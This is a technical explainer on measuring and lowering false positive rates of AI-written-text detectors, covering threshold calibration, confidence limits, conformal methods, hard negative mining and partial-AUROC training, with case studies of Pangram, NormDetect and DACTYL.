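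Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary privacy attacks, both with an accuracy of 50.05%. One identifies 0.1% of the people in a dataset with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given person, so only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

They found a similar problem in a real attack on an image classifier. The attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the classifier makes only a small error on it. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified none of the training images. They recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole curve of TPR against FPR on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low FPRs. Later work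 on these attacks followed this recommendation. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two attacks with the same AUROC of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPRs.

AI-text detection went through a similar change a little later. Hans and colleagues criticized the papers introducing two well-known detectors, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, for reporting only AUROC and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Their own tests used an FPR of 0.01%, the lowest they could measure reliably with their computing budget. Many researchers use 1% instead. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), for example, uses the TPR at 1% FPR and credits the choice to Krishna and colleagues, who studied paraphrased AI text in 2023. A 1% FPR is a loose standard for accusing people, because it would allow 90 false accusations in the school with 9,000 human essays.

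The two fields also use the measure for different reasons. Privacy researchers want to find attacks that give reliable results for even a few people, because those attacks are dangerous. A detector that reliably flags only a few essays is weak, but its users can accept that as long as its flags are right.

### The Neyman–Pearson approach

Judging a detector at a fixed false positive rate follows the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis, which stands until the evidence against it is strong enough, is that a human wrote the text. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts for which the detector wrongly rejects this hypothesis. In the Neyman–Pearson approach, one first sets the highest acceptable false positive rate, then looks for the test with the highest true positive rate within that limit.

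The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies that test. For each text, divide the probability that an AI would produce it by the probability that a human would, and flag the texts with the highest ratios until the FPR limit is used up. The limit works like a budget. Flagging a text costs its share of human writing and buys its share of AI writing, so the best strategy is to buy the best value first. Here is an invented example with only four kinds of text:

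| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |

With an FPR limit of 1%, the best test flags kinds 1 and 2 and has a TPR of 70%. Flagging kind 3 as well gives the highest accuracy on a balanced test set, since kind 3 is more common in AI text than in human text. This raises the accuracy from 84.5% to 92.5%, but it also raises the FPR to 10%.

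No detector that uses only the text can exceed 92.5% accuracy here, however well it is trained, because humans and AIs both produce all four kinds. Schnell gives ½(1 − TV) as the general formula for the lowest possible error rate with equal numbers of human and AI texts. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any test can reach. In the example, TV is 0.85, so the lowest error rate is 7.5%. Longer texts can carry more evidence, which can increase TV.

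Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this reasoning to universities. A teacher usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so "a human wrote this" covers many writing styles, and an FPR that is low on average can be high for a student whose natural style resembles AI text. Garland concludes that any useful detector that judges a single text must falsely accuse some students, and that better engineering can't prevent this. The argument holds if human and AI writing overlap, but it doesn't show how much they do. Pangram made no errors on human passages or plain-prompt AI text in Epoch AI's June 2026 test, which suggests that the overlap is small for such texts. It could still be large for particular students, or for AI text that someone has edited.

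A fine-tuned classifier approximates the Neyman–Pearson test. If half of its training texts were AI-written, its logit estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so flagging the texts with the highest scores is close to flagging those with the highest ratios. The threshold for a fixed FPR can also be set using human texts alone, as *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) does for web posts at an FPR of 0.1%. The FPR doesn't depend on which language models are in use, so a new model may lower the TPR but can't cause more false accusations unless people start to write differently.

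### When misses cost more

A low FPR is the right priority when false accusations do the most harm. The general rule is to flag a text if its likelihood ratio is higher than

(cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose a school considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed AI essay, and 10% of its essays are AI-written, so there are nine human essays for each AI essay. The ratio then has to exceed 20 × 9 = 180. In the example with four kinds of text, the school should flag only kind 1, which gives a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 0.1%.

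Someone collecting web pages to train a language model may want only human writing. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. If discarding a human page is only as bad as keeping an AI page, the collector should discard a page when the ratio exceeds 65/35, or about 1.9, which covers kinds 1, 2 and 3. Detector A is also the better choice here. From 10,000 pages, of which 3,500 are AI text, A would discard 325 human pages and leave a collection that is 2.8% AI text. B would discard only 6 or 7 human pages but leave a collection that is 18% AI text. The collector can gather more pages to replace the lost ones, but if the detector keeps discarding the same kind of human writing, that kind will be underrepresented.

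Websites that screen reviews and comments for AI text are somewhere in between. Cui and colleagues note that missed posts stay online, but that a falsely flagged writer may lose a review or an account, so they choose an FPR of 0.1%. A site that only moved flagged posts further down the page would do less harm with each false positive and could use a looser threshold.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* also advises lowering the threshold where misses do more harm and raising it where false accusations do. It suggests that users limit the error that matters more to them and pick the detector that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. The school should therefore compare TPRs at a fixed low FPR, and the collector of web pages should compare FPRs at a fixed high TPR, such as 95%.

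## How is the threshold set, and how small an error rate can a test prove?

A school that accepts an FPR of 0.1% still has to find the score that produces it. A threshold of 0.99 might flag 1% of human texts with one classifier and 0.01% with another, so testers score a collection of human texts and read the threshold off the results:

1. Collect human texts like those the detector will check, leaving out any that its developers used in training. These texts form the calibration set.
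2. Score every text and rank the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply the number of texts by the chosen FPR and take the score at that rank as the threshold. With 2,000 essays and an FPR of 1%, this is the 20th-highest score, and the detector flags anything that scores at least as high.
4. Leave the threshold alone, score a second set of human texts and count the flags.

Because the threshold is set so that 1% of the calibration texts reach it, only the fourth step tests the false positive rate. Reusing training texts in the first step is a worse mistake. The classifier has learned to give those texts low scores, so the threshold comes out too low and the detector flags too many texts by new writers.

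Some developers don't fix the FPR when they set the threshold. Pangram chose the threshold for its downloadable open models that gave the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on a validation set. Maximizing F1 doesn't cap the FPR. In the earlier example with four kinds of text, F1 on a balanced test set peaks at 0.93 when the detector flags kinds 1, 2 and 3, which make up 10% of human texts and so give an FPR of 10%.

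A low FPR also requires a fine-grained score. Cui and colleagues tried Luminol-AIDetect, a detector that takes a majority vote over five features. The vote flagged 14.2% of their human calibration texts, so they replaced it with a continuous score to set an FPR of 0.1%.

The highest-scoring human texts determine the threshold, so errors in a few of them can hurt detection. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written mathematics, describes how software that reads text from scanned pages can insert symbols that AI models commonly use into human writing. Those human texts then score higher, which raises the threshold, and the detector catches less AI text.

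### One document in a thousand

With 1,000 calibration texts and a target FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is the score of a single text, the one ranked highest. Another 1,000 texts from the same source would have a different top score, so the threshold would move. The detector's true FPR, the share of all human texts of that kind that it would flag, therefore depends on which texts happened to be sampled.

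Statisticians can calculate how much. If the threshold is the *k*th-highest of *n* scores, and no scores tie, the true FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, whichever detector produced the scores. For a target of 0.1%, this gives:

| Calibration texts | Texts at or above the threshold | True FPR in 95% of draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
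| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

A tester who aims for 0.1% with 1,000 texts may end up with a detector that flags one human-written text in 270, or one in 40,000. Large calibration sets cost money when the detector is a paid service. *SnapJudge* reset Pangram 4's threshold to an FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 human passages, the most its budget allowed, so the threshold depended on the scores of about three passages.

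### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods turn the ranking into a guarantee. Suppose a tester has *n* calibration texts and a new human text from the same source. Before anyone looks at the scores, the new text is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top *k* places is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1). The method computes

*p* = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

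for each new text and flags it if *p* is no larger than the chosen FPR. If four of 1,999 calibration texts score at least as high as an essay, its *p* is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. The method flags it at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. The guarantee holds for good and bad detectors alike, though a bad one will catch little AI text.

With *n* calibration texts, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so an FPR of 0.1% needs at least 999 texts. With fewer, the method never flags anything. Cui and colleagues had this problem with MCP, a conformal method that sorts texts by length and sets a separate threshold for each length range. When the ranges were 100 tokens wide, most contained fewer than 999 of the 3,000 human texts, so MCP could not flag any text in them. MCP did best with a single range for all lengths, catching 46.7% of AI texts, but the same score caught 50.5% with an ordinary threshold.

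The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the tester could have drawn, so the ranges in the table above still apply to any one threshold. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is below 0.1% must set the threshold higher than the conformal rule does. With 3,000 texts, the conformal rule uses the third-highest score as the threshold, but only the highest score gives that confidence.

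Other detectors let the user choose the error rate. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a trained classifier on a public website, where users pick a subject area and a limit on the FPR. Its threshold is designed to hold the FPR at that limit, unlike the thresholds of earlier detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT. The default limit is 5%, so a school that didn't change it would accept up to 450 false accusations among its 9,000 human essays.

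All these guarantees assume that new human texts resemble the calibration texts. A threshold calibrated on news articles guarantees nothing about student poems. Even small differences can matter. When Cui and colleagues inserted invisible zero-width spaces into 1,000 human texts, Binoculars flagged so many that the researchers could no longer rule out an FPR above 1%. Calibration texts can also be out of date. Zhou and colleagues kept only human texts from before ChatGPT's release, which avoids AI text but misses any changes in how people have written since.

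### How much zero false flags can prove

A detector that flags none of *n* human texts may still have a true FPR above zero. If the true FPR is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of no flags is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A test with no flags therefore shows with 95% confidence that the true FPR is below about 3/*n*.

Even when a test finds no false positives, the upper limit on the FPR is often well above zero. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero after both correctly classified 200 human texts, but a detector with an FPR of 1.5% would pass the same test 5% of the time. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists a 0% FPR on 91 essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English exam, where the limit is about 3%. For Epoch AI's 495 human passages, the limit is 0.6%,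 which could still mean 54 false accusations among the school's 9,000 human essays.

When a detector does flag some texts, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method to find the highest true FPR that would still give a 5% chance of that few flags or fewer. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side. If a detector flags one of 5,000 research abstracts, its observed FPR is 0.02%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

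The largest outside check of Pangram 4's false positives is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which ran the detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period and treats those pages as human-written. Pangram 4 flagged two of them. An open detector flagged 1,593, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those, which the study takes as evidence that the open detector was wrong about them.

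| Human texts | Source | Detector | False flags | Upper 95% limit on FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 TOEFL essays | Masrour and colleagues | Pangram 3.3 | 0 | 3.2% |
| 200 benchmark texts | *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 each | 1.5% |
| 495 passages | Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero | 0 each | 0.6% |
| 600 machine-translated academic texts | Masrour and colleagues | Pangram 3.3 | 1 | 0.8% |
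| 9,687 English documents | Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 20,100 web pages | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 | 0.03% |

Small counts of false flags can't show which of two good detectors is better. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon had one false flag and Pangram had none, which is no basis for preferring Pangram. Rounding can also hide a false flag. Pangram lists an FPR of 0.000 for its version 3.2 on 2,038 human texts, but one flag would also round to 0.000.

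These limits assume independent texts. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, notes that 99 authors wrote Epoch AI's 495 passages. If a detector always gave the same result for every passage by the same author, the test would have only 99 independent observations, and the limit would rise from 0.6% to 3%. The errors on the admissions essays were close to independent, so the true limit is probably much closer to 0.6% than to 3%.

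They also assume that the detector was not trained on the texts. The TOEFL essays come from a 2023 study, and the Pangram 3.3 model card warns that developers can easily train on a public benchmark after its release. If the essays were in the training data, zero flags on them would be little evidence of how often the detector flags other students' essays.

To show that an FPR is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 human texts with no flags. A detector with a true FPR of 0.0041% would pass this test only 29% of the time. If the test uses 150,000 texts, the upper confidence limit on the FPR stays below 0.01% with up to eight flags, and the same detector would pass about 83% of the time.

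### NormDetect and the two reviews

Cui and colleagues checked their thresholds more thoroughly than most testers. They wanted a detector that a website could run on every section, such as reviews, recipes or forum posts, without falsely flagging too many people in any of them. Their texts come from RAID, a public benchmark of human and AI texts in which some of the AI texts are edited to disguise them. They set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 human texts, 375 from each of eight types. They then measured the TPR on 600 AI texts and the FPR on another 7,521 human texts, with 1,000 of each type except reviews, which had only 521.

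Their own detector, NormDetect, builds on Binoculars. Someone can disguise AI text by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets or adding invisible characters. Readers see no difference, but the tokenizer splits the text into many more pieces, to which a language model assigns low probabilities. Binoculars detected 75.5% of unedited AI texts, 4.2% of those with look-alike letters and 2.0% of those with invisible spaces. Restoring the normal characters ("normalization") raised the last two figures to 56.3% and 62.0% without adding any false positives.

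Normalization can't undo paraphrasing or misspelling, so NormDetect adds a small trained classifier for each type of text. Each classifier uses eight measures of how predictable the text is, how evenly that predictability is spread and how long the text is. The final score is a weighted average of the classifier's output and the normalized Binoculars score, after both are put on the same scale. Cui and colleagues used training data to choose a weight of 0.4 for the classifier, requiring the FPR to stay at or below 0.5% in every part of those data. The combined score caught 55.5% of AI texts, while either part alone caught about half.

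Setting an average FPR of 0.1% doesn't protect every group of writers, so Cui and colleagues added a pass mark. For each text type, and for all types together, the upper 95% limit on the FPR had to be 1% or lower. Some of the results were:

| Detector | AI texts caught | False flags among 7,521 | Highest upper limit for any text type | Passed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 | 0.91% | Yes |
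| Normalized Binoculars | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% | Yes |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% | No |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% | No |
| RADAR | 0.3% | 2 | 1.20% | No |

Among the detectors that passed, NormDetect caught the most AI text. The fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 caught 164 more of the 600 AI texts and wrongly flagged one fewer human text, but it failed because it flagged two of the 521 human-written reviews. If it had flagged only one, the upper limit on its false positive rate for reviews would have been 0.91%, and it would have passed.

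The pass mark is stricter for reviews because there are fewer of them. A detector could flag four of 1,000 human-written texts of any other type and pass. NormDetect did this on Reddit posts, an observed FPR of 0.40%, while DeBERTa-v3 failed for flagging two of 521 reviews, or 0.38%. RADAR, an older trained detector, had the fewest false positives of all, but it also failed because both were on reviews. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% on reviews would flag at least two of 521 about 10% of the time, so the test gives little reason to think that DeBERTa-v3 is less safe than NormDetect. DeBERTa-v3 does have an advantage that may not last outside the benchmark, because it trained on 5,692 RAID texts covering the same language models and disguises as the test. NormDetect's small classifiers used those texts too, but its Binoculars score needed no labeled examples.

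The counts of false flags also show how much chance affected the thresholds. With a threshold at the third-highest of 3,000 scores, a detector should flag an average of 7.5 of the 7,521 human check texts, and between about 1 and 20 in 95% of cases. Of the 18 detectors in the main comparison, only Fast-DetectGPT, with 21 flags, and Luminol-AIDetect, with 26, fell outside that range. The threshold that gave Fast-DetectGPT more false flags also let it catch more AI texts. When Cui and colleagues lowered NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21 human texts, it caught 61.2% of AI texts, about the same as Fast-DetectGPT.

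Details of the threshold search also matter at this level. RAID's software raises the threshold in steps and stops at the first value that meets the target. Two versions of the same score with identical rankings caught 49.3% and 50.5% of AI texts, only because the steps fell in different places. That gap is about a quarter of NormDetect's 5-point gain over normalized Binoculars. The gain held up, at 3.2 and 4.7 points, when Cui and colleagues redrew the calibration and AI texts. The choice of language models matters far more. When a pair of newer Gemma models replaced the two Falcon models, normalized Binoculars caught only 1.3% of AI texts and NormDetect about 14%.

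### Pangram 4's headline figures

Glickenhaus and colleagues report an FPR of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one error per 24,000 documents. The Decoder notes that this figure comes from the company's own benchmarks. Kharisma, who works for a company that sells an AI writing tool and checks its drafts with Pangram, lists the texts behind the headline figures. The FPR was measured on 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, the FNR of 0.3396% on 519,993 texts by 26 language models, and the AUROC of 0.9916 on Pangram's own collection of texts.

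An FPR of 0.0041% on a million texts means 41 flags. Kharisma gives a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%, but 41 flags in a million give 0.0029% to 0.0056%. Kharisma's narrower interval would fit a sample of about two million texts. Either way, the sample is large enough to show that Pangram 4's FPR on this kind of text is below 0.006%. Nobody can check who wrote a million web pages, so some may be AI-written. Any of those that Pangram flagged would count as false positives and make the published FPR too high.

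The two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.9966, which is higher than the published AUROC, so the published AUROC must describe different texts or a different score. A score with that AUROC must miss at least 0.84% of AI texts at an FPR of 0.0041%, two and a half times the published FNR. The gap would be explained if the AUROC came from a harder collection of texts, since Kharisma reports an FNR of 1.24% across 18 languages and 5.3% for Urdu. It could also arise if the AUROC came from Pangram's score for AI involvement, which is separate from its labels and could rank texts less accurately than they do. The FPR also depends on whether "Mixed" labels count as flags, as in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, so 0.0041% is the chance of any false label only if the company counted every kind.

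Two outside tests are consistent with the low FPR, but neither is large enough to confirm it. At 0.0041%, Pangram 4 would flag about 0.8 of the 20,100 control pages on average, and two or more about 20% of the time. Confirming the rate would take about 73,000 human texts with no flags. The FNR looks less reliable. Pangram 4.1 missed 3.3% of the fully AI-written texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, ten times the published rate for Pangram 4. On a benchmark of non-English texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the AI texts.

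The published FPR is also specific to English web pages. *SnapJudge* plots Pangram 4's labels on mathematical text at an FPR of 0.004%, the rate given in Pangram's technical report. However, Pangram's model card puts text dominated by mathematical notation outside the detector's main scope. The FPR of earlier versions varied a lot by type of text. Masrour and colleagues list an FPR of 0.04% or less for ten of the twelve types on which they tested Pangram 3.3, but 0.49% for 12,769 poems. Pangram flagged about 63 of those poems, which gives a 95% interval of 0.38% to 0.63%.

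## How are classifiers trained to make few false accusations?

Raising a detector's threshold lowers its FPR but also its TPR. To make fewer false accusations without missing more AI text, developers have to make the classifier better at separating human and AI text, especially for the few human texts that score as high as AI ones. Adding ordinary training data does little to lower those texts' scores. Some developers search for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and train on them. Others use a loss function that focuses on such texts.

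### Why ordinary training stalls

Emi and Spero trained classifiers on larger and larger random samples of human texts and their mirrors. The gains leveled off at about 40,000 examples per type of text, or roughly 400,000 in total. Even with a million examples, accuracy stayed below 98%. An error rate of 2% on human texts would mean 180 false accusations in the school with 9,000 human essays.

The classifier soon gets most texts right, and after that only the few hard ones change its weights much. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) describes a classifier trained on batches of 24 texts. If 1% of texts are still hard, 79% of such batches contain none. As this would predict, the developers saw runs of batches with nearly zero loss followed by one with very high loss. These jumps can destabilize training, so they used a low learning rate, which makes each update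 smaller, and capped the size of updates. Both measures also limit how much the classifier learns from each hard text.

A bigger random sample contains more hard texts, but in the same small proportion. A classifier with an FPR of 0.1% wrongly flags only about 10,000 of every 10 million random human texts. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, but generating mirrors for tens of millions of them would have cost far too much.

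### Hard negative mining

Scoring a text takes much less computation than generating a mirror for it and training on both. Developers can therefore run a partly trained classifier over the whole pool and keep only the human texts it wrongly flags as AI-written. These are called hard negatives ("negative" because the label is human). The technique comes from computer vision, where a program trained to find objects learns little from the empty background that fills most photographs.

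Emi and Spero set aside 4 million texts for testing and used the rest as follows:

1. Take a random sample of human texts, generate a mirror for each, and train a classifier on both until it stops improving. They started with 360,000 texts, 40,000 for each of nine types.
2. Score every human text in the pool.
3. Pick human texts at random from those that the classifier flagged, up to 10,000 of each type.
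4. Generate a mirror for each one, and add the human texts and the mirrors to the training set.
5. Retrain, and go back to step 2 until the new classifier is no better than the last one.

The mirrors in step 4 matter because hard negatives often have something in common. If many of them are formulaic hotel reviews and the developers add only the human reviews, the classifier could learn that every formulaic hotel review is human. A mirror is an AI-written review of the same hotel, with the same star rating and length, so the classifier has to find some other difference.

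Pangram says on its website that its initial dataset didn't have enough signal to raise accuracy from 99% to 99.999%, and that several rounds of this search bring the false positive rate close to zero.

### The 2024 results

Emi and Spero measured the FPR on the human texts they had set aside, before and after mining:

| Type of text | Human texts available | FPR before | FPR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
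| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 1,000,000 | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Creative writing | 300,000 | 1.51% | 0.02% |
| Writing by English learners | 165,000 | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 23,000 | 0.75% | 0.04% |
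| Email | 16,000 | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of the ten types | | 2.29% | 0.02% |

On Wikipedia articles, false accusations fell from 534 to 5 per 10,000. The classifier had never seen the test articles, so it can't have memorized them.

The size of the pool limits how many false positives the search can find. At the original FPR of 1.81% on reviews, 15 million reviews would contain about 270,000 false positives, many more than the 10,000 that Emi and Spero needed. Half a million news articles would contain only about 2,750, and 23,000 student essays about 170. Emi and Spero didn't mine student writing because they had too little of it.

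The report is inconsistent about student writing. Its text says that performance did not change and attributes this to a shortage of data, but its table shows the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. If the table is right, hard negatives of other types reduced false positives on essays. But a rate of 0.04% on 23,000 essays would be only about nine false positives, and the test set was probably much smaller, so the evidence is weakest for the type of text that schools care about most.

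Emi and Spero kept email out of training to test whether the gains extend to unfamiliar text. The table shows the FPR on email dropping from 6.60% to 0.00%. Elsewhere in the report, however, a mined classifier that had not trained on email has an FPR of 0.8% on the Enron email collection. It made no errors only after it was trained on most of those emails and tested on the remaining 1,000. The 0.00% in the table may belong to this later classifier, in which case it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar text. An FPR of 0.8% would still be a large improvement on 6.60%, but it is 40 times the average for the other types of text.

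The test texts came from the same collections as the training pool, so the table shows how mining affects accuracy on similar text. The report also includes a benchmark of 1,976 documents, some of them copied by hand from websites. On that benchmark, Pangram's FPR was roughly 0.7%, about a third of GPTZero's 2%. That is only about seven errors on 1,000 human texts, but a detector with a true FPR of 0.02% would almost never make that many.

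The table also leaves out the TPR. A classifier could flag fewer human texts by flagging fewer texts of any kind, although the mirrors added in each round make this less likely. In the benchmark, Pangram caught more than 97% of the texts from each of eight language models at an FPR of 1%. That result doesn't show how many it would catch at 0.02%, a limit 50 times as strict.

### A loss function for the low end of the curve

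Cross-entropy scores each text separately and adds up the results, so it rewards a classifier for improving on any text, including those with scores far from any threshold a school would use. Developers can instead train on an objective closer to the measure they care about.

Like AUROC, a partial AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, but with an FPR limit of 5% it uses only the highest-scoring 5% of human texts. The two-way partial AUROC also sets a minimum TPR, and if that is 50%, it uses only the lower-scoring half of the AI texts. With 1,000 texts of each kind, AUROC covers a million pairs, and this two-way version covers the 25,000 (50 × 500) that the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

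Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained classifiers on this measure using a method called deep X-risk optimization, or DXO. ("X-risks" are measures that compare AI texts with human ones, such as AUROC.) A count of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps, so training can't follow it smoothly. DXO gives each pair a smooth penalty instead, for example

penalty = max(0, 1 − (score of AI text − score of human text))².

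The penalty is 0 when the AI text scores 1 and the human text scores 0, and it is more than 1 when the human text scores higher than the AI text.

The method also has to concentrate on the hardest pairs without sorting the whole dataset at each step. For this it uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst plausible weighting of the data instead of the plain average. For one AI text and *n* human texts with penalties ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the loss is the largest possible value of

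(sum of *p*ⱼℓⱼ) − λ × (sum of *p*ⱼ log(*np*ⱼ)),

where the weights *p*ⱼ add up to 1. The part after λ is a charge for moving away from equal weights. The maximum has a simple form. Each weight is proportional to exp(ℓⱼ/λ), and the loss becomes

λ × log(average of exp(ℓⱼ/λ)).

Suppose an AI essay scores 0.8, 99 human essays score 0 and one human essay scores 0.9. Pairing the AI essay with each human essay gives a penalty of 0.04 for each of the 99 pairs in which the AI essay scores higher, and 1.21 for the pair in which it scores lower. In a plain average, that last pair would get 1% of the weight. Under the robust loss it gets 3% if λ is 1, 78% if λ is 0.2 and 99.9% if λ is 0.1. A small λ makes the loss depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring human texts. The two-way version has a second setting, λ′, that shifts weight toward the lowest-scoring AI texts in the same way.

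DXO resembles hard negative mining, but it puts more weight on hard texts already in the training set, while mining adds new ones.

### The DACTYL test on student essays

Thorat and Caines built DACTYL, a dataset of tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and stories. They gave 11 language models human examples to imitate, which makes the AI texts harder to spot. They trained five networks, ranging from 4 million to 434 million weights, with cross-entropy and with DXO.

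A simulation of use in a school compared two of the resulting classifiers: ModernBERT-base trained with cross-entropy, which had done best on DACTYL's own student essays, and DeBERTa-V3-large trained with DXO. On the familiar essays, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, ModernBERT caught 96.9% of the AI text and DeBERTa caught 96.2%.

They kept the thresholds from the familiar essays and moved to other collections, with 3,958 human essays, some by English learners at a South Korean university, and 5,120 AI essays, many disguised by paraphrasing or swapping words:

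| Threshold | ModernBERT, cross-entropy: FPR | TPR | DeBERTa, DXO: FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set for 5% FPR | 94.7% | 94.1% | 15.6% | 94.6% |
| Set for 1% FPR | 92.9% | 90.1% | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Set for 99% precision | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.66% | 84.2% |
| Score of 0.5 | 91.4% | 85.7% | 5.9% | 91.4% |

The cross-entropy classifier's best false positive rate (FPR) was 91.4%, at which it falsely accused about 3,618 writers. At every threshold, it flagged a larger share of human essays than of AI essays, so a flag was weak evidence that a person had written the essay. The DXO classifier's best FPR was 0.66%, at which it falsely accused 26 writers and still caught 84.2% of the AI essays.

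The loss function doesn't explain all of this gap, because DeBERTa-V3-large has almost three times as many weights as ModernBERT-base. Thorat and Caines compared the two losses within each network, using a two-way partial AUROC with an FPR limit of 30% and a minimum TPR of 40%. On the unfamiliar essays, switching from cross-entropy to DXO raised DeBERTa's result from 59.6 to 88.9 out of 100 and ModernBERT's from 27.3 to 49.6. It slightly improved the results of the two smallest networks and lowered distilRoBERTa's from 39.4 to 30.8. With cross-entropy, DeBERTa scored more than twice as high as ModernBERT, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

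Neither loss helped much on two older collections, MAGE and AuTexTification. No classifier scored above 8 out of 100 on either, even with the FPR limit at 30%. Thorat and Caines suspect that training on AI texts that imitate a human example didn't prepare the classifiers for texts written without such an example.

A classifier trained with DXO can also have a higher FPR on new text than its threshold was set for. When Thorat and Caines set DeBERTa's threshold for an FPR of 1%, it flagged 3% of the new human essays, and the threshold for 5% flagged almost 16%. DXO's penalty, like AUROC, doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. In the 2026 PAN contest, a DeBERTa classifier trained with DXO had an AUROC of 0.989, but only about 80% of its verdicts were right.

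### Hard texts and bad texts

A text can look hard because it is mislabeled or damaged. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, warns that mining doesn't distinguish such texts from difficult ones. The two-way partial AUROC loss has the same weakness, since it puts most of its weight on the worst cases and can overfit to outliers.

Thorat therefore filtered the training data first. Five very small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, scored every text several times with slightly different weights to measure how much the scores varied. A classifier voted to reject a text if it misclassified it and its scores for that text varied little. Thorat kept a text if at least three classifiers voted to keep it and no more than one voted to reject it. This removed 12% to 17% of the texts in each of three datasets.

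One of Thorat's classifiers, with an extra step that recalibrated its scores, came second in the contest with 0.974, behind the winner's 0.975. That score averages five measures, none of which is the TPR at a low FPR, so it is a weak measure of how rarely the classifier makes false accusations. The contest also didn't test the filter on its own.

The filter removes texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, which are the texts that Emi and Spero searched for. If the classifier is confident that a text labeled human is AI, the label may be wrong, or the writer's natural style may resemble a language model's. Few of Emi and Spero's hard negatives can be mislabeled AI text, because their human texts predate ChatGPT. Developers who mine newer writing are more likely to include AI text mislabeled as human.

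### What Pangram changed later

For a contest based on the RAID benchmark, Emi, Spero and Masrour retrained a classifier that made few false accusations on the benchmark but missed a lot of text from older models such as GPT-2. They picked the 50,000 AI texts that it got most wrong, added the matching human texts and trained it again. The retrained classifier tied for first place on disguised AI texts but produced some extra false positives. Pangram's commercial version at the time missed more text from old models and had a lower false positive rate.

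They also hid between 15% and 75% of the tokens in about half of the training texts, so that the classifier couldn't rely on a few giveaway phrases. When they chose which saved version to keep, they gave false positives three times the weight in the loss.

If half the training texts were AI-written and developers gave the human texts three times the weight, an ideal classifier would score a text 0.5 only if it were three times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. The weighting would lower every logit by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so weighting alone mostly reduces false positives by increasing misses, as raising the threshold does.

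According to the January 2026 model card for Pangram 3.1, by Emi and colleagues, the company weighted the loss and calibrated the scores to make a false positive five times less likely than a miss, and it adjusts the logits again after scoring. That ratio doesn't hold for every kind of text. Pangram 3.1 falsely flagged 3.50% of 12,769 human poems but missed only 0.20% of AI-written creative texts. Masrour and colleagues reported in May that version 3.3 lowered the false positive rate for poems to 0.49%.

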